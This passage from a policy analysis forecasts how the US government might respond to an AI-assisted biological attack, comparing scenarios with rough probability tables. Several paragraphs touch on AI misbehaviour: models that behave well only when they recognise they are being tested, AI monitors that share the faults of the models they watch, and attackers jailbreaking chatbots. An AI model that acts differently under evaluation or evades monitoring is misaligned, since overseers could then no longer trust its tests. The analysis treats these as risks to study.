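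If officials set up a testing program in the weeks after an attack, it would probably begin with biology, since the public would be asking about that. Adding tests for deception later might be fairly easy, because the same office could run them and developers would be used to giving it access. This is perhaps the best reason to think a response to misuse could help with misalignment, but officials would have to want to extend the program after the emergency is over.

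### Responses that could make misalignment worse

One danger is a rush to build defensive AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. After an attack, Congress might pay AI companies to build systems to design drugs, watch for outbreaks and run laboratories, and might exempt that work from new safety rules. The danger from misalignment would grow if those systems were more capable and had less human supervision.

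But "defensive AI" covers very different systems. A program that picks out unusual genetic sequences in wastewater has no obvious way to pursue aims of its own, and neither does a tool that suggests proteins for a laboratory to test. An AI agent that plans experiments, orders materials and controls equipment could do far more damage if it were misaligned, particularly in a laboratory that handles pathogens. Congress could fund the narrow tools without funding the agents, but a bill that only promised money for "AI biodefense" would leave that choice to agencies and contractors.

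A smarter chatbot might be better at spotting a poisoner who pretends to be a student. It might also be better at recognizing when its developers are testing it, and a model that behaves well only during tests is harder to evaluate. Developers face a trade-off because a model that understands its situation poorly is easier to trick. They could reduce this trade-off by using separate, less capable filters to watch for dangerous requests.

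According to Krishnan, Painter told the Senate that companies also rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because agents work too quickly for detailed human supervision. If an attack led to new duties to monitor users, companies would rely on AI monitors more. The extra monitoring might catch an agent misbehaving as well as a person planning harm, but it would be much less useful if the monitor had the same faults as the model it was watching.

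Secrecy could also do harm. If the White House put the security agencies in charge of AI safety after an attack, fewer outsiders would see evidence of deceptive behavior by AI systems, and agencies that wanted powerful AI for their own purposes would judge whether it was safe. A real or suspected link between the attack and China would strengthen the case for building AI faster.

Finally, a new law might lead legislators to think they had dealt with AI. NSTM-6 may have reduced the pressure for a screening law in this way. A "biological AI safety act" that covered only chatbots and DNA orders could make it harder to interest Congress in a second bill a year later, even if the first had been worth passing.

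### Preparing before an attack

Because the default response would focus on misuse, people worried about misalignment want to prepare now for a warning shot. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments are bad at acting on predictions about technology, and that a disaster lets advocates ask for a response to a demonstrated failure instead. Its proposals include deciding in advance what different events would show and how people should respond, because panic and commercial interests will affect how everyone interprets an event once it has happened.

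Other advocates suggest keeping draft laws ready and getting to know officials before they need their help. Lederberg and his allies did this for civilian biodefense in the 1990s and saw their ideas adopted after 2001. Some campaigners would rather teach the public about the risk in general than about a specific scenario, because people may dismiss a real event that doesn't match the scenario they remember.

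Better investigations would help whatever the cause was. Rep. Lieu's office says the AI Kill Switch Act would preserve forensic records of serious incidents. After a biological attack, investigators could use those records to check whether the model had recognized signs of harmful intent and whether the developer's monitoring had detected anything. A criminal trial of the attacker might never answer those questions, since prosecutors would need to prove only what the attacker did.

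The attack could legitimately raise concerns about misalignment if a company had tried hard to stop its model from helping poisoners and had failed. Legislators could then reasonably ask how well the company would control a much more capable system. The attack would still be limited evidence about misalignment, because a model that helps a poisoner is doing what its user wants, whereas a misaligned system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Advocates who claimed that a poisoning proved AI was about to take over would deserve skepticism, and they might find it harder to be taken seriously after a clearer case of misalignment.

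Preparing for a disaster is different from hoping for one. Some people have told campaigners that they hope for a warning shot, which appalls many of the campaigners because they are trying to prevent such deaths. Krueger calls the hope "grim" and suggests imagining having to tell the public that the experts knew about the danger but thought people were too stupid to understand it until some of them had died.

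Waiting for a disaster also has practical drawbacks. It gives people less reason to do the slow work of persuasion that would make the disaster count as a warning, and more reason to exaggerate weak evidence that one has happened. The response to a disaster might make things worse, and a severe pandemic could leave governments unable to deal with AI at all. Less harmful events can also draw attention. Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, but it led to a Senate hearing on rogue AI within three months.

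## How would the facts of the attack change the response?

Even with the same poison and the same chatbot, policies could be very different depending on whether five people died or police found the poison before anyone touched it. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how the US government would respond to an AI-assisted biological attack, so the forecasts below are inferred from earlier attacks and from what the government did in 2026. They assume an attack in 2027, with Democrats in control of Congress and President Trump able to veto what it passes.

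### The facts that would matter most

| Fact | Direction in which it pushes |
|---|---|
| Number of deaths | Even a few deaths make new laws and money much more likely |
| Who the victims are | Attacks on Congress or the press bring faster action than the poisoning of a relative |
| Proof of AI's role | Early, clear proof directs attention to AI, while late or weak proof leaves it on policing and biodefense |
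| Hosted or open-weight model | A hosted model gives officials a company to act against, while an open-weight model leaves them little to switch off |
| Developer's country | An American developer faces hearings and lawsuits, while a Chinese model brings calls for bans and for faster American development |
| The attacker | Prosecutors can deal with an American in custody, while a foreign or unidentified attacker makes people expect more attacks |
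| The safeguard that failed | Legislators try to repair that one first |
| Other crises | A related crisis makes the attack look like part of a trend, while an unrelated one competes for attention |

Whether anyone dies would probably matter most, since the ricin letters that hurt nobody changed little. The exact number of deaths may matter less than whether people expect another attack.

Blame would depend largely on which safeguard had failed. If a DNA supplier had shipped a dangerous sequence without checking the customer, Congress would have a bill ready, and the chatbot might become a side issue. If a chatbot had answered dangerous questions that the attacker asked openly, most of the anger would go to its developer. If the attacker had jailbroken the model, the developer could present itself as another victim, although Anthropic's experience in June suggests that officials might not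 accept this. A company would be in the worst position if it came out that its filters had flagged the conversation and nobody had called the police.

The response would also depend on whether the chatbot had only answered questions or had encouraged the attack. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit in which a Florida man's family alleges that Google's Gemini convinced him he was part of a vast conspiracy and sent him to Miami's airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck, which never arrived. Google says the conversations were part of a long role-play. If an attacker's chat records showed similar conversations, legislators would find it harder to treat the attack as simple misuse.

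### How AI's role would come to light

Police would most likely learn about the AI's role from the attacker's phone or computer. After a shooting at Florida State University killed two people in April 2025, prosecutors examined the suspect's devices. They say he had talked to ChatGPT extensively and asked when the student union was busiest, according to The New Republic's *Florida Criminally Investigating ChatGPT Over Role in School Shooting*.

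The provider's records could confirm what was on the attacker's device, or replace that evidence if the attacker had destroyed the device. According to Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026), OpenAI says it found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to police. But the company looked only after it heard about the shooting. A provider may also keep a conversation for long only if a filter has flagged it as dangerous, so if the filter missed the attacker's conversations, the provider may already have deleted them.

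A confession would be faster than either. Police said the man charged with possessing ricin in Ohio had told an officer about it himself. Investigators would still need to check what a suspect said about AI, because the suspect might blame a chatbot to seek a lighter sentence.

Laboratory tests can identify the agent and sometimes its source, but they cannot show who advised the attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain that tracing an agent takes early samples, a record of how it emerged and spread, and reference material for comparison. Software can help with the comparison. In a 2020 competition, one system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of a set of engineered plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that geneticists use as tools. It could identify only laboratories whose work was in its training data, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are mostly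 missing from public collections.

These investigations can take a long time. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put the delay at nearly twenty years for the anthrax that escaped from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Police and health officials also compete for the same samples, which police want to preserve as evidence and health officials want to share so that others can develop treatments. A federal protocol calls for them to meet immediately and settle such conflicts, but no single authority oversees it, and the White House has lost much of the biosecurity expertise that the protocol depended on.

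AI's role in a toxin attack could become public within days if police had a suspect in custody and an unlocked phone, but it might never emerge if they had no suspect.

### When officials suspect AI but cannot prove it

This uncertainty matters more for some measures than for others. Congress can buy vaccines and require DNA suppliers to screen orders without knowing whether the attacker used AI. Only new duties for AI developers really depend on showing that AI helped, and even there a president or a prosecutor can act on much less evidence than Congress would want. The Commerce Department, for example, restricted Fable about a day after officials heard of a flaw that had harmed nobody.

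The Florida case is the closest example so far of a deadly attack with a disputed AI role. In April 2026, a year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and demanded its policies and training materials on threats of harm. He said a person who had given the same advice as ChatGPT would face a murder charge. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had asked the state legislature for limits on AI, although President Trump wanted states to follow federal policy. After a biological attack, a state could also act first, while federal officials were still arguing about how to interpret the chat logs.

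Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with what they happen to see and miss what developers hide. Suspicion without proof would make this worse, because a company that kept good records and handed them over would be in the news every day, while one with no records might escape attention.

The response to a false suspicion could also continue after the suspicion was disproved. Suppose an expert showed at the attacker's trial, two years later, that every useful answer the AI gave had been on the first page of a web search. Officials could have lifted an emergency order by then, as they lifted the one on Fable, but Congress would be unlikely to repeal a law because of the expert's testimony.

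### Published forecasts of the government's response

We found only one published forecast that compares the government's response with and without an AI disaster. It came from a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Participants gave a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would restrict the computing power used to train AI models, and a 30% chance if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first.

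A threefold increase is a useful rough guide, but only five or six people answered a typical question. The definition of a moderate catastrophe was also very loose. It included any disaster that led a senior official from one of five major powers to express public concern, so even a foiled plot might have qualified. Many participants reasoned that a warning shot could win support for measures that had previously seemed too extreme.

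Other forecasts don't depend on an attack, but they help to show how likely new rules are without one:

- In June 2026, traders on a play-money site put the chance at 40% that a government would order OpenAI or xAI to restrict a model before 2027, according to Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*. Spread over the remaining months, that is about 8% a month.
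- In July 2026, a prediction market gave a 17% chance that the US government would ban public use of an open-source model by the end of the year, according to Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?*. People had traded only about $260 on the question.
- In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or order would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 12% a year.
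- In January 2026, Manifold showed a 37% chance of a new federal AI safety requirement that year, but only three people had traded.

For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with strong forecasting records which future events would be most informative about the risk of human extinction from AI. The most informative question it compared was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would then respond badly. This suggests that the response to a disaster matters a great deal, but it does not show how likely a good response is.

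Government planning has a similar gap. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically matched a wide range of AI crises with the capabilities governments would need to handle them.

### Four cases compared

The percentages below are rough judgments. The differences between rows deserve more trust than any single figure.

| Case | Federal order restricting public access to a named AI model, within a month | Law requiring screening for all DNA buyers, within a year | Law placing binding safety duties on AI developers, within a year | At least $1 billion in extra biodefense money, within a year |
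|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Foiled toxin plot with chatbot records | 10% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Attack the size of the anthrax letters, American hosted model | 50% | 60% | 35% | 70% |
| The same attack, Chinese open-weight model | 35% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Large outbreak of disputed origin | 10% | 35% | 20% | Over 95% |

The first row starts from published forecasts where they exist. The chance of an order is a little below Manifold's monthly figure because Manifold's question also counts orders from outside the federal government. The chance of an AI law is a little above Metaculus' yearly figure because the new Congress seems more interested in passing one. No published forecast covers screening, so the screening estimate balances the bill's broad support against its failure to advance in 2026.

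A single attack could not prove a 60% forecast wrong, so each case also lists an outcome that would be hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the forecast.

### A foiled toxin plot with chatbot records

Suppose police arrested a man with ricin in his home and found weeks of chatbot conversations on his phone, but nobody was ill. Prosecutors would charge him with possession, and the developer would close his account and strengthen its filters within days. The White House might ask developers to accept voluntary testing for biological dangers. The man's own state could well do more than the federal government, as Florida did.

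Congress would probably hold a hearing, and sponsors of existing bills would mention the case in speeches. Congress would be unlikely to pass a bill within a year unless it was already close to passing. Spending on testing AI models might rise by a few tens of millions of dollars, with much of the money coming from existing budgets.

Whether the chatbot had made any difference would get little attention. If the man pleaded guilty, no court would need to decide whether he could have made the ricin without it, and the developer would have little reason to publish an answer. Officials would then learn almost nothing about uplift from one of the few real cases.

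Confidence in this forecast is high because similar cases are fairly common. The ricin case in Ohio led to a federal indictment (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*) but to no obvious change in policy. ICCT counted at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI, and Congress passed no AI safety law in response to any of them. The forecast would look wrong if the president signed such a law within a year and its sponsors cited the plot as their main reason.

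### An attack the size of the anthrax letters, with an American hosted model

If an attack killed five people and made 17 ill, and police found within two weeks that the attacker had used a leading American chatbot, the developer would very probably (about 85%) withdraw the model or restrict its answers on biology within days. A formal government order is less likely, because officials would have less to order if the company had already acted. Export law would also be poorly suited to a case involving an American attacker. The White House would probably also speed up its DNA screening policy and extend its testing of AI models to biology.

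A screening law is the most likely statute because it would fill a known gap and Trump could sign it as an extension of his own policy. A law for AI developers would be much harder to pass. Its estimated chance is 35%, below the 45% that would result from tripling the 15% in the first row, as the Metaculus workshop might suggest. The estimate is lower because of Trump's opposition and because two deaths in Florida, with extensive chat records, led to a state investigation but no federal law. If Congress did pass one, it would probably require developers to report serious incidents and accept outside audits, without creating a power to suspend models.

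Biodefense might get a few billion dollars. The increase after 2001, about $6 billion in today's money, is closer to an upper limit than to a likely amount. Agencies would probably spend the first of the money on treatments for whichever agent the attacker had used. Open-weight models and tests for deceptive behavior by AI systems would get little attention.

Confidence in this forecast is moderate. The anthrax letters are a good precedent for the attack, and the order against Fable is a good precedent for emergency action against an AI company, but such an attack and such an order have never happened together. A quick arrest would roughly halve the chance of large new spending, because people would have less reason to expect another attack. The reasoning would be wrong if the chatbot were still giving strangers the same help a month later, or if Congress regulated AI developers but left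 DNA screening voluntary for private buyers.

### The same attack, with a foreign open-weight model

If the attacker had run a Chinese open-weight model on his own computer, officials would learn of the model only by seizing the computer in working order. Any response aimed at AI would therefore probably be slower, even with the same number of deaths.

Once the model's name was public, hosting sites would probably remove it (about 85%), and the White House would probably ban it from federal agencies and contractors within weeks (about 75%). A ban on public use would be less likely, because officials would struggle to find the legal authority for a ban and struggle even more to enforce it. The government might also sanction the developer, but if the model came from an ally such as France, it would be more likely to make a private request to the company.

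Congress would more likely than not pass some version of the House recommendations on Chinese AI. American developers would have a better chance of avoiding new duties than if one of them had supplied the model. They could argue that the attack showed why the country needs American models, and some members of Congress already think so. Biodefense money would be slightly more likely, because a Chinese connection would give both parties another reason to spend it, even if the attacker had no link to China's government.

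Copies that people had already downloaded would get little attention. American open-weight models with similar abilities might also go without serious review for some time, although a future attacker could use one just as easily.

Confidence in this forecast is low because no government has tried to withdraw a freely copied AI model after a killing, and because the response would depend heavily on relations with China at the time. The forecast would look weaker if Washington restricted American open-weight models before Chinese ones, or took no action against the model for three months.

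### A large outbreak of disputed origin

In one scenario, hospitals in several countries report an unfamiliar respiratory virus. Scientists disagree about whether it was engineered, and there is a rumor that the person responsible used AI. In the first weeks, the president would declare a health emergency, restrict travel and ask Congress for money. AI companies would offer their models for vaccine research, and officials would be reluctant to switch off any AI system that hospitals were using.

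Congress provided $8.3 billion within about six weeks of the first American COVID-19 case, and the first package would probably be at least as large this time. Nearly all of it would go to treatment, testing, vaccines and economic relief. A screening law could pass as part of a larger bill, but disagreement over the cause would give opponents a reason to delay it. Opponents of an AI law would have the same reason, and would also argue that the country needed AI to fight the disease.

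Neglect could hamper the investigation. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local health departments, and a court ordered it to restore part of the money, but only to the states that had sued. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the cuts weakened the monitoring that investigators would need to tell an engineered outbreak from a natural one. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, which makes foreign samples harder to get. The United Nations has a procedure for investigating suspected biological attacks but has never used it for one.

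Chat records might disappear while responders were busy with patients. An early request to AI companies to preserve conversations about related viruses would take little effort, but it could raise privacy objections that officials would need to settle. Few people would be likely to think of making one in the first weeks of an epidemic.

The forecast of emergency money deserves high confidence because COVID-19 is a strong precedent, but the forecasts about AI deserve low confidence. A government that wanted to blame AI could act on a rumor, much as Trump's second administration restricted research while the origin of COVID-19 was still unsettled. The forecast would be wrong if Congress imposed binding rules on AI developers in the first year, while intelligence agencies still disagreed about the cause. It would also be wrong if investigators established within six months that somebody had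 made the virus with AI's help. The response could then be far harsher on AI companies than any figure in the table suggests.
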